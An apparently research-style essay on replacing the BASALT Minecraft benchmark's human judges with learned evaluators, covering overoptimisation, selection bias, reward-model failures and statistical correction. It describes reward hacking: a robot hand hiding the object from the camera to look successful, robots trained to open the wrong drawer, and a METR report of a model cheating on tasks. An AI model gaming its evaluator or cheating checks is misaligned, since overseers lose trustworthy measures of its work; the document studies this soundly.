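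The organisers had never objected to automatic scoring on other tasks. Their 2021 proposal suggested that entrants test their methods on a tree-chopping task that has a reward, and use the reward to simulate a human judge. The simulation applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the true rewards, after multiplying them by a constant β that controls how reliable the judge is. The simulated judge prefers an attempt worth four points to one worth three 73% of the time when β is 1, and 95% when β is 3. The simulation needs a known reward, so it can't be used for BASALT tasks such as making a waterfall. A learned evaluator would allow similar automatic scoring on the BASALT tasks themselves, which is what Shah's argument rules out.

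### Is a trained network a specification?

A preference model learns its standard for beautiful waterfalls from human verdicts, which people can give without being able to explain them fully. Nobody writes the model's weights by hand or can read the standard off them, so the model isn't a specification if that means a statement of what counts as success. *Mavrl* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from several types of feedback, similarly says that experts often find it easier to give judgements than a complete formal specification.

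The 2021 proposal's claim that other metrics would probably need a formal specification looks too strong. The proposal itself mentions a system that learned to summarise articles partly from human comparisons, even though the qualities of a good summary are hard to formalise. It is hard to see why the same approach could never produce a usable metric for waterfalls. A good evaluator would arguably even be a success for BASALT, since its developers would have used human feedback to learn what people want, which is what the organisers hoped to encourage.

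But Shah's argument applies no matter who wrote the scorer. Training needs only a function that turns a video into a number, and a finished preference model is such a function. A learner can treat a fixed network's scores as definitive, just as it does those of a hand-written reward function. The network returns a score for any video, even one unlike those the judges saw, and the training algorithm uses that score like any other.

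*Mavrl* suggests one reason some of these scores may be poor. Each type of feedback provides only partial information about the reward. Demonstrations, for example, constrain it only along the paths the experts took, but a network still produces scores everywhere else. Hand-written reward functions have gaps too, but a careful reader can find some of them in advance, for example by noticing that a reward for emptying a bucket also rewards making a puddle. Developers often can't find a network's gaps until an agent's behaviour reveals them.

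An evaluator that learns from people can capture qualities that nobody could write down, but anyone can still use it as a reward function.

### When entrants train their own reward models

BASALT never banned learned rewards. Milani and colleagues report that KAIROS used Preference-Based IQ-Learning in the 2022 round. While the agent was training, people compared pairs of videos of its attempts, and a small network attached to VPT learned a reward from their answers. The agent learned from this reward and the demonstrations at the same time. KABasalt aimed for a similar approach, though its main contribution was making VPT work with existing imitation and reinforcement learning software.

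Neither team did well. KAIROS averaged −0.36 and KABasalt −0.38, close to the baseline's −0.32. The differences are too small to mean much, but learning a reward had not given either team an advantage.

If the organisers supplied the reward model, teams would no longer have to find out for themselves what people want. When the organisers retrained the finalists' agents, they allowed at most ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks, so teams had to decide which questions were worth asking. A shared evaluator would already incorporate thousands of human judgements, and teams would compete mainly at raising a known score, which would make BASALT much more like MineRL Diamond. The loss might be smaller in practice, since none of the top teams in 2021 used live human feedback.

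A shared evaluator would also not penalise teams for its own mistakes. Human judges mark down an agent that has learned the wrong behaviour from its team's faulty reward model, but an official evaluator with the same fault would give that agent a good score.

NotYourRL's 2021 reward model illustrates the danger. It predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but the team had lacked the time to ask people for preferences. Instead, it assumed that demonstrations always win, that the agent's clips beat those of a random agent, and that later clips beat earlier ones. A model could learn to apply these rules without learning much about caves or waterfalls. The learned reward didn't help, so the team submitted an agent trained only by imitation, which came third. The team lost only some effort because the reward model was a private tool, but if it had been the official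 evaluator, it would probably have favoured whichever agent looked most like a demonstrator.

### Measuring agents without training on the score

A defender of automatic evaluation could reply that developers should use the evaluator only to check finished agents, never to train them. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* defends a similar distinction in the search for AI systems whose goals match their developers'.

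The post compares two ways of finding a French speaker. Alice looks for someone who can translate a phrase, and the first person who succeeds does speak French. Bob puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who can say a particular sentence in French. If the first passer-by doesn't speak French, they get the translation from ChatGPT and take the money. Alice's test is informative because she selects among people as they are, while Bob's reward gives people a reason to find a way to pass without speaking French.

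The same difference can arise with agents. Suppose 30 of 100 agents do a task well, and an evaluator passes 90% of these and 15% of the rest. It passes about 38 agents, of which 27, or 72%, are good. Now suppose developers train all 100 agents on the evaluator's score until they all pass. In the worst case, this training only teaches them to satisfy the evaluator, so the share of good agents among those that pass falls to 30%, and passing provides no information about which agents are good.

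The post acknowledges that selection has limits too. If 1% of candidates are good, and good ones are twice as likely as bad ones to pass, a candidate that passes has only about a 2% chance of being good.

A more serious difficulty for BASALT is that researchers usually measure an agent repeatedly, changing it each time and keeping the better version. Many rounds of this selection can have much the same effect as training, and even one round inflates the score. If a developer makes eight equally good versions of an agent, and the evaluator's errors on them are independent and follow a bell curve, the top score will on average be too high by about 1.4 standard deviations of those errors. With 100 versions, it will be too high by about 2.5 standard deviations.

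*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the earlier post, argues against strictly separating scores used for training from scores used for checking. It says that some proxies are more useful in training and others are better saved for checking, and that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure the result. For BASALT, this means an evaluator could help during development, but the more developers rely on it at that stage, the less they can learn from its scores about the finished agent.

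The high cost of human judging is the main reason for wanting a learned evaluator, but it also protects the benchmark by limiting this kind of tuning. At the organisers' 2021 estimate of $100 per submission, scoring 100 versions of an agent would cost $10,000. A learned evaluator could score them for a small fraction of that.

### Public, hidden and changing evaluators

Shah's reply to the commenter contains an exception to his own argument. The organisers could have scored agents with a program that read the simulator's internal state. The rules barred entrants from reading that state, so they could not have used the program as a reward function. The organisers considered the idea but could not think of tasks for it that they liked as much. The argument therefore applies only to evaluators that entrants can use.

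If the evaluator is public, entrants can train on it, and the argument that it defeats the benchmark's purpose applies in full. An evaluator hidden behind a leaderboard is harder to train on, but entrants can still submit many versions and keep the one with the best score. In 2022, 63 teams made 504 submissions, an average of eight each, and instant scores would probably encourage more.

If the organisers keep the evaluator hidden and run it only once, at the end, they avoid most of the problem, because entrants are in the same position as they are with human judges. However, the BASALT judgements are public, so an entrant could train a similar evaluator on them, and an agent that exploits the copy might well exploit the original. A hidden evaluator also can't help developers check whether a change improved their agent before the deadline.

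The organisers could also replace the evaluator regularly, much as a commenter on Shah's newsletter suggested. Training a new one each round on judgements of the latest agents would limit how long any exploit kept working. It would make scores from different rounds impossible to compare, but that is already true of BASALT's human ratings. Cost is a larger problem, because the 2022 judgements cost nearly $15,000 and collecting a new set every round would use up much of the saving. A replacement trained on the old judgements would be cheaper but would probably repeat many of the old mistakes.

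BEDD is more exposed to tuning than the competitions were because it is a standing benchmark with no submission deadline. Milani and colleagues also published the seeds of the test worlds so that everyone can compare agents in the same worlds. A developer with only the seeds can run an agent in those worlds but still needs people to judge the results. With an automatic evaluator as well, the developer could tune the agent to the exact worlds used in the final comparison without any human judges.

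### Human judges are proxies too

Shah treats human judgement as the standard to protect, but a judge's verdict on a video is also a proxy for designer intent. The 2021 proposal accepted this proxy and told entrants to optimise for the ratings. If only the judges' verdicts count, an evaluator that reproduced them exactly would rank agents just as well.

GoUp's victory in 2022 shows how far those verdicts can be from what the organisers hoped to learn. The team noticed that an agent could approach all four tasks the same way, by walking around, finding a target and doing something there. They labelled almost 26,000 images from the demonstration videos and trained networks to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Hand-written scripts handled much of the rest. To build a house, one script checked that the ground was really flat and could level it by digging or placing blocks.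 Others put up the pillars, walls and doors.

GoUp's agent really did build things and the rules allowed any method, so GoUp did not trick the judges. GoUp's labels also count as human feedback under the proposal's broad definition, which covers any information about what the designer wants. But the labels only taught the agent to recognise things such as flat ground. The programmers supplied the knowledge of how to build a house there, and the judges couldn't tell this from the videos.

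KAIROS has tried both approaches. In 2021 it won with a design much like GoUp's, including a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images, and also won the prize for the most human-like agent. In 2022 it followed the organisers' intent and won only a research prize. The research prizes were worth $1,000 each, against $7,000 for first place. The competition's advisors awarded them after reading about the methods and watching videos of the agents. KABasalt and UniTeam received two votes each, and KAIROS received one.

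The organisers therefore needed a second group of people, with different information, to reward what the judges could not see. A learned evaluator given only the videos would have the same limitation, so GoUp's victory is not a reason to prefer human judges to learned ones.

Human judges have other advantages. They can apply a task description sensibly to behaviour nobody expected. In the comments on his newsletter, Shah points out that a person judging whether the Hopper robot moves quickly to the right would give a very low score to one that stands still. Judges also differ, so a trick that works on one may fail on another, whereas every copy of a network has the same weaknesses. Judges can also report any tricks they spot.

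Learned evaluators are better than human judges in some respects. They apply the same standard to the first video and the thousandth, and a model trained on many people's verdicts can average out some individual quirks. But it will tend to reproduce the mistakes that judges share, and it will add some of its own. If judges overrate agents that move like people, an evaluator trained on their verdicts will probably overrate them too.

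### Wrong rankings and a different test

An automatic evaluator could harm BASALT by ranking agents wrongly. It could also change what the benchmark tests, so that developers no longer have to work out what people want. Making the evaluator more accurate reduces the first risk but not the second.

If a public evaluator always agreed with a large panel of careful judges, even about agents nobody has built yet, its rankings would be correct. But every team could train on it, so winning would mainly show that a team was good at maximising a reward it had been given. A flawed evaluator kept secret until the end would misrank some agents, but the teams would still have had to work out for themselves what people want.

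| Evaluator | Ranking of agents | Must teams work out what people want? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect and public | Correct | No |
| Perfect and secret until the end | Correct | Yes |
| Flawed and public | Partly wrong, and probably worse once teams train on it | Only if people give the final scores |
| Flawed and secret until the end | Partly wrong | Yes |

In practice, a public evaluator would be flawed. If people still gave the final scores, entrants would have an unreliable score to use alongside the demonstrations and the task description. This fits the organisers' view that a reward function should be one piece of evidence about what the designer wants. Teams that trusted the evaluator completely would risk losing to teams that noticed its mistakes. This test would differ from the one Shah described in 2021, in which developers start with no score, but it would still be useful because developers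 often have to work with measures they know are imperfect.

The 2021 test may be difficult to preserve in any case. The organisers wanted BASALT to resemble the real world, where developers can use any tool they have. Those tools now include vision-language models that can grade a Minecraft video from a written prompt, as GPT-4o does in AutoEval. The 2022 competition limited the extra data and public models in a submission to 30 MB, which is far too small for such a model, but BEDD's rules set no such limit. Even without an official BASALT evaluator, developers can make their own and tune their agents against it. The organisers can still decide whether a score from such an evaluator determines who wins.

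## What happens when agents are optimised against a learned evaluator

An evaluator that scores most attempts accurately can still overrate many of those it scores highest. An attempt can earn a high score because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and searching for high scores will find both kinds. Developers search a little when they choose among finished agents, more when they tune an agent against the score, and most when they train on it.

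### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose an agent's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that across agents both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 agents' scores is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is a score of about 3.55.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. When quality and error both average zero, it is

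expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

With equal variances, the winner's true quality is half its score, or about 1.77. The table also covers a perfect evaluator and one whose errors vary three times as much as quality does.

| Standard deviation of the error | Average score of the best of 100 | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
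| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 |

Even the noisiest evaluator here beats choosing at random, which would give an average quality of 0. But a developer who treated the winning score of 7.93 as the agent's true quality would overestimate that quality tenfold.

In this model, the winner's true quality keeps rising with the number of candidates, but more slowly than its score. Gao and colleagues point out that if selection on this sort of noise were the only problem, true quality would never fall as the score rose. In their experiments it did fall, so there must also have been another cause.

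A learned evaluator's errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields agents of only average quality. A very high score then usually comes from one enormous error and the agent could be of any quality, whereas with bell-curve errors it usually reflects both good quality and a fairly large error.

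For example, suppose one agent in 1,000 does something the evaluator badly overrates, by anything from ten points to many thousands. A group of 100 agents has a 90% chance of containing no such agent, in which case the winner's quality is still about 1.77. A group of 10,000 contains about ten such agents, and the most overrated one wins regardless of its quality. The winner's expected quality is then close to 0, so the larger search has removed the whole gain.

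Developers often try to limit the damage by penalising an agent during training for departing from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed. For example, an agent might behave as before in 999 of 1,000 attempts but gain 1,000 undeserved points in the other. Its average score would rise by one point even though its behaviour had hardly changed.

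It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two text reward models looked light-tailed, including those for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Some of their proofs also require errors to be independent of quality, which they think is probably not true of real errors. Enormous errors are impossible if the score is bounded, as a yes-or-no verdict or a probability is, but the score of a Bradley-Terry preference model is unbounded.

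### Choosing among finished attempts

A yes-or-no evaluator can't give one attempt an enormous score, but it still accepts some failures. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models a program that collects several attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random. Let p be the share of attempts that succeed, τ the share of successes that the evaluator accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. With N attempts, the chance of submitting a success is

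(τp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = τp + f(1 − p)

If an agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts, and a learned evaluator accepts 90% of successes and 15% of failures, then submitting the first accepted attempt gives a 50% chance of success with up to five attempts and 58% with up to ten. More attempts can't raise the chance above 60%, because 40% of accepted attempts are failures. With a perfect evaluator, ten attempts would give an 89% chance.

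The limit is much lower on hard tasks, dropping to 11% with the same evaluator if only 2% of attempts succeed. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a related effect in mathematics, where an answer that passes only after many others were rejected is more likely to be wrong. On a task like MakeWaterfall, which most of the 2022 agents did badly, many passing attempts could therefore be false successes.

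In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), judges chose among stored runs of agents on 14 tasks. A single run succeeded 22.9% of the time. When GPT-5.2 chose among ten runs, its choices succeeded slightly less often, which suggests that on some tasks it preferred convincing failures to real successes, though with 14 tasks the drop could also be chance. The success rates of two other methods peaked at five runs and then declined.

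The harm from a weak evaluator is easier to measure in mathematics, where every answer is right or wrong. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) used a checker to choose among 32 answers to each problem. With a perfect checker, 77% of the chosen answers were right. Flipping 10% of its verdicts at random reduced this to 53%, and flipping 30% reduced it to 29%, not far above the 21% for a single answer. A checker that looked only at format also got 21%, because its verdicts, though consistent, had little to do with whether the answer was right.

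In one test environment of *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a vision-language judge gave a robot agent that took a shortcut a higher score than agents that explored more, though all of them failed. No one had trained the agent to maximise the judge's score, but a developer who picked the top scorer would still have selected the agent that took the shortcut.

### Tuning against the score

Tuning repeats this selection many times, usually among small changes to one agent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates what can happen when a change makes an agent worse by some amount e and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e. A developer who keeps the change only if it seems to help will keep it about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured effect will average a gain of about 0.53e, although the real effect is a loss of e. A developer who tries many bad ideas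 and few good ones could therefore record steady progress while the agent gets worse.

Direct measurements of this effect in agents are still weak. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) chose the revision of an agent's instructions that scored best on a set of training tasks. That revision scored 0.20 lower on new tasks than on the training tasks. The paper attributes 0.09 of the gap to differences between the two sets of tasks and 0.11 to the selection itself, but the interval for the second figure (−0.08 to 0.33) includes zero. The test used only 20 new tasks, and the paper estimates that confirming the overstated gain would take about 60.

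Researchers sometimes report results selected in this way. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) trained agents in Minecraft and other environments on rewards from a vision-language model, combining a score for the current state with a comparison between states. The paper found that scores worked well where progress was easy to measure, and comparisons were more reliable in long or visually ambiguous tasks. But some of its experimental comparisons used three training runs and five test episodes from each run's best checkpoint (a saved version of the agent). If the same episodes determined which checkpoint was best, the results are probably somewhat too high.

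### Early experiments with training on human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the usual way of training an agent on a learned evaluator. Throughout training, people compared clips of the agent's latest behaviour, each one or two seconds long. KAIROS later used a very similar set-up in BASALT.

The method worked well on tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to check the result. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. The Hopper robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

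The results were much worse when the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the real goal, and maximising that part could produce bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training rather than supply a fixed dataset beforehand.

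Fresh human feedback doesn't help if the judges make mistakes. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the people comparing the clips, and a reward model that agreed with them perfectly would have rewarded the trick. OpenAI solved this case by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

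Gao and colleagues later measured how true quality changes as a model is optimised harder. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised the language model against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

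They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n, the language model wrote n answers and the reward model picked one. In the other method, reinforcement learning changed the language model itself. The researchers measured the distance d from the original model as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R followed these formulas:

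Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. As an illustration with made-up values, take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score reaches its peak of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 148 answers. By 60,000 answers, the largest number the researchers tried, it would have fallen to about 0.66. The smaller reward model's own score would still be rising, so a developer who looked only at that score would see no reason to stop.

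Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed close to chance. For each task, BASALT has only 411 to 521 comparisons with a winner. The threshold comes from text and may not apply to video, but it gives some reason to doubt that an evaluator trained on those judgements would stay reliable under much optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not identify an explicit law for the effect of dataset size, so a developer can't use their formulas to work out how many judgements would be enough.

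Some newer methods train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Robotics researchers have recently begun to train robots with general-purpose reward models, which score a video of a robot against a written instruction. One of these, RoboReward, often gave its top score when the robot handled something other than the bowl it was supposed to move. *Robometer* (2026) reported this fault and introduced a reward model that improved training results by 55%.

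In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) then found a similar fault in Robometer. In their main experiment, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer. The upper drawer was already partly open, and pulling it further while failing to open the middle one counted as a wrong-object failure. Before training on any of the rewards in the table, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made this mistake in 14.1%. The table shows the change in percentage points after training on each reward.

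| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back in place | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Training on the simulator's record serves as a control. It used the same robot, task and training method, so the extra wrong-object failures must come from the learned rewards. The effect also appeared on a physical robot, in 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

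A developer would probably not have noticed, because the robot succeeded more often after training. Robometer had also looked accurate beforehand, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong object, the figure was only 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure hid this because most failures were obvious. Based on the published numbers, Robometer ranked successes above those other failures about 91% of the time.

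Training on Robometer raised the robots' average Robometer score by 0.137, compared with 0.062 for training on the simulator's record. The robots trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often and were probably no better at opening the right one, but a benchmark scored by Robometer would have ranked them first.

Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a formula for training under a penalty for departing from the original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies each outcome's original frequency by exp(score / β), then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if it scores better than the outcomes it can replace, even if it isn't the best.

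BASALT's waterfall task could work the same way. The organisers' baseline agent already tended to walk up to natural waterfalls without building any. Suppose an agent builds a waterfall in 10% of attempts, films a natural one in another 10% and does nothing useful in the remaining 80%. The next table shows the formula's predictions for two imaginary evaluators. Both give useless attempts a score of 0.1, but only one scores built waterfalls above natural ones.

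| Outcome | Before training | Weak optimisation (β = 0.25) | Strong optimisation (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built, if built scores 0.8 and natural 0.7 | 10% | 46% | 88% |
| Natural, with the same evaluator | 10% | 31% | 12% |
| Built, if built scores 0.7 and natural 0.8 | 10% | 31% | 12% |
| Natural, with the same evaluator | 10% | 46% | 88% |

With either evaluator, weak optimisation produces more real waterfalls and more false ones. Stronger optimisation corrects the problem if the evaluator ranks outcomes in the right order, but otherwise makes it much worse. When the order is wrong, true success rises from 10% to 31% and then falls back to 12%, similar to the pattern Gao and colleagues measured.

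Luo and colleagues also tested the explanation on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube on a block next to a decoy. They correctly predicted from the untrained robot's attempts which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training on Robometer raised the share of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they predicted and did not increase it in the other two.

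The last row of the drawer table shows the results of their fix. They re-rendered each attempt with every object the instruction did not name back in its original position, then scored the new images with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer no longer earned any credit. Minecraft's organisers could perhaps do something similar by reloading a test world from its seed and checking whether the waterfall in an agent's final view was there before the agent started.

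### When training on a learned evaluator helped

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, report a failure and a success with the same vision-language model. They first asked the model whether a simulated robot had completed its task and used the answers as rewards. On a nut-fitting task, the predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never succeeded. The model had often judged attempts complete while they were still in progress.

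The researchers then changed only the model's instruction. A second model proposed new wordings, and a program tested them on three demonstrations, cut off at many different points to include both unfinished and finished attempts. The program gave 100 times as much weight to avoiding false successes as to recognising real ones. For a task in which the robot had to pick up and place a can, the share of unfinished clips that the model accepted fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of real successes it recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%.

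Training with this stricter evaluator raised the success rate by up to 40% in simulation. On a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the evaluator worked about as well as a success criterion defined by hand. A missed success only slows learning, but the agent can learn to repeat a failure that earns a reward.

Some of the best wordings would have looked wrong to a person. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the stick looked red to the model when seen next to the robot's gripper. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that such a wording could fail if the camera or lighting changes.

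Training on a judge has also improved agents that operate computers. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used a vision-language model that looked at the final screenshot and decided whether the agent had finished. They estimated how often it made each kind of mistake, then corrected its verdicts:

corrected reward = (verdict − false acceptance rate) / (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

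The evaluator's verdict is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If its false positive and false negative rates are both 10%, the corrected reward is 1.125 for an accepted attempt and −0.125 for a rejected one. On three benchmarks, training on corrected rewards increased success rates by an average of 12.6 percentage points over the original agent, compared with 7.5 points for training on the uncorrected verdicts.

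This correction would not have stopped a robot from opening the wrong drawer. It gives the right reward on average only if all failures are equally likely to pass the evaluator, and a convincing failure that passes still earns the full 1.125. On a single operating system, accepted attempts also still earn a fixed amount more than rejected ones, so some of the improvement may come from more stable training instead of better judgement.

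Results also differ between reward models on the same task. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a reward designed to guide a robot step by step without changing the goal of the task, and reported higher success rates in simulation and on real robots. *Dream2Reward* (2026) later compared it with a new reward model on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. The new model's score rose along with true success, but many agents trained on Robo-Dopamine earned more reward without getting closer to finishing the task. The comparison covers only two tasks and comes from the paper that introduced the new model, but the simulator, not either reward model, measured success.

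The evaluator can also learn from the agent's own attempts. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trained a reward model on robots' good and bad attempts, using the final outcome of each. The reward model can therefore adapt as the robots change, much as Christiano and colleagues recommended. Success rates on real robots rose by 20% to 26%. But this method needs the true outcomes of the attempts, which on BASALT would require more human judging.

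Other researchers have concentrated on making judges accept fewer failures:

- *VLAW* (2026) counted a robot's attempt as a success only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. False successes fell substantially on 40 attempts that the researchers had labelled by hand.
- *OSReward* (2026) found that judges of computer-use agents mostly erred by accepting unfinished tasks, because they relied more on the agent's written history than on the screen. The paper trained new reward models specifically to avoid this.
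- *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports false acceptance rates of 1% to 8% for its own judge, compared with 30% or more for earlier ones.

These improvements are worthwhile, but a low error rate on existing attempts doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will stay accurate once an agent trains against it. Robometer also looked accurate before training. The evaluators that worked were good at rejecting the failures their agents could easily produce, such as stopping halfway or moving the wrong object.

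Most of these experiments relied on a simulator's record or a success criterion written in advance for the final check, rather than on people. *SIMA 2* (2025), which describes Google's agent for playing video games, is a partial exception. For tasks that no program could check, five people independently rated each video. The agent's success rate was about twice its predecessor's, both on these tasks and on those scored automatically. However, this doesn't show how well an agent trained on a learned evaluator would do, because SIMA 2's reinforcement learning on the training games used tasks with programmed checks, and the agent was also built on a much more capable model than its predecessor.

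### What applies to BASALT

Current agents also exploit hand-written checks, so going back to them would not remove the problem. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. Worthless entries have also fooled the automatic judges on some public leaderboards.

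The selection arithmetic applies to any benchmark whose scores contain errors, including BASALT, although the figures depend on how large those errors are and whether they are independent of quality. Christiano and colleagues' results on early feedback also come from a setting close to BASALT's. Their reward models learned from human comparisons of videos of agents, and the BASALT judgements are a fixed set collected before any new agent trains. BASALT attempts last minutes instead of seconds, which probably makes a fixed evaluator harder to build.

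The drawer experiment is the closest modern parallel because it had a learned evaluator that looked at images, an agent in a world with several similar objects, and a failure that resembled success. The exact percentages won't carry over, since an agent's starting behaviour determines which mistakes it can learn to repeat. The tests with computer-use agents are less similar because their judges may read text or rely on a single screenshot, and many of their tasks have a definite end state.

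Gao and colleagues' curves and the experiments with mathematics are only analogies for agent benchmarks. They show that true quality can fall while a score rises, and that a small error rate can waste much of a large search. A BASALT developer can't use them to decide how many videos to judge or when to stop training. Gao and colleagues also measured "true" quality with a gold model that was itself a learned evaluator, so the fall they found was in another model's score.

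None of these experiments measured over-optimisation on the qualities that led BASALT to use human judges. The researchers needed to compare the learned score with the true result, so they chose tasks with a clear outcome, such as opening a drawer or closing a microwave. Measuring over-optimisation on beauty or building style would require people to judge the agents again after training.

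## Using learned evaluators while people keep the final say

A benchmark can use both human and model judgments. BEDD's rule for the BASALT tasks is the simplest way to do this. Developers may use automatic scores for quick feedback while they work on an agent, but "the final evaluations must be conducted with human evaluators". Other benchmarks count a model's verdicts towards the final score, and use people to correct those verdicts or to judge only some of the attempts.

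### What BEDD's rule protects

Milani and colleagues list this rule alongside four others. Agents may use only the images on the screen, and researchers may not modify the environments. If researchers simplify the controls for one method, they must do the same for the methods they compare it with. They must also use TrueSkill to calculate ratings from attempts in the published test worlds. None of these rules limits how developers use an evaluator before the final test.

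The human test keeps the evaluator's mistakes out of the published ratings. If an agent has learned to film natural waterfalls because the evaluator overrates them, human judges can still mark it down. The test also keeps new results comparable with the 2022 leaderboard, which was based on human judgments. Milani and colleagues released software that lets a researcher add a new agent to the existing recordings and send judges a link, so nobody has to repeat the earlier comparisons. In 2022, the average agent took part in about 90 comparisons per task. Running that many for a new agent on all four tasks would cost about $1,750 at BEDD's price of $4.87 per comparison.

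However, judges see only the agents that developers submit, and developers may have used the evaluator to choose them. In the earlier example with 100 candidates and an evaluator whose errors vary as much as true quality, the highest scorer's true quality averages 1.77, while the best candidate's averages 2.51. Judges can measure the highest scorer accurately, but they can't recover a better candidate that the developer has discarded.

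Sending people a shortlist would help. If the developer gives the ten highest-scoring versions to people who reliably pick the best, the version they pick has an average quality of about 2.4, which recovers most of the loss. A shortlist works less well when the evaluator makes a few very large errors, because the most overrated versions could fill all ten places. To guard against this, the developer could include some versions chosen at random or some from before the tuning began.

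The rule also can't catch mistakes that the evaluator learned from human judges. An agent tuned on the evaluator's scores may already be good at producing attempts that fool people by the time it reaches the human test.

### Correcting an evaluator with a few human verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method that uses a few trusted labels to correct many cheap ones. A benchmark could use it to estimate how often an agent wins its comparisons. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes how PPI works when a model is the judge.

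Let h be the human verdict on a comparison and e the evaluator's verdict, with 1 for a win by the agent and 0 for a loss. People judge n comparisons. The evaluator judges the same n and N others. The estimated win rate is

estimate = average of e over the N comparisons + average of (h − e) over the n comparisons

For example, suppose the agent wins 60% of 2,000 comparisons judged by the evaluator. In 100 other comparisons, judged by both the evaluator and people, the agent wins 58 according to the evaluator and 50 according to people. The evaluator seems to overestimate the win rate by eight points, so the corrected estimate is 52%.

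This estimate is right on average, however biased the evaluator is. Its precision depends on its variance:

variance = Var(e) / N + Var(h − e) / n

The second term shrinks only with more human verdicts, whereas the first shrinks with more evaluator verdicts. If the evaluator often disagrees with people, the second term can be so large that the developer would do better to ignore the evaluator. When outcomes are balanced and errors are equally common in both directions, this happens if the evaluator and people agree less than 75% of the time.

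A tuned version avoids the problem by mixing the estimate with the plain human average:

tuned estimate = λ · estimate + (1 − λ) · average of h

The best value of λ is Cov(h, e) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(e)), where Cov(h, e) measures how strongly the two sets of verdicts move together. The variance is then

variance = Var(h) / n − Cov(h, e)² / ((n + n²/N) · Var(e))

With this value of λ, the variance is never higher than that of the human verdicts alone.

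Suppose people judge 100 comparisons and the evaluator judges 2,000 more. They agree 80% of the time, and each says the agent wins half of its comparisons. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Var(h) and Var(e) are both 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Without the evaluator, the variance is 0.25 / 100, or 0.0025.
2. Both say the agent won in 40% of comparisons, so Cov(h, e) is 0.40 − 0.25, or 0.15.
3. The best λ is 0.15 / (1.05 × 0.25), or about 0.57.
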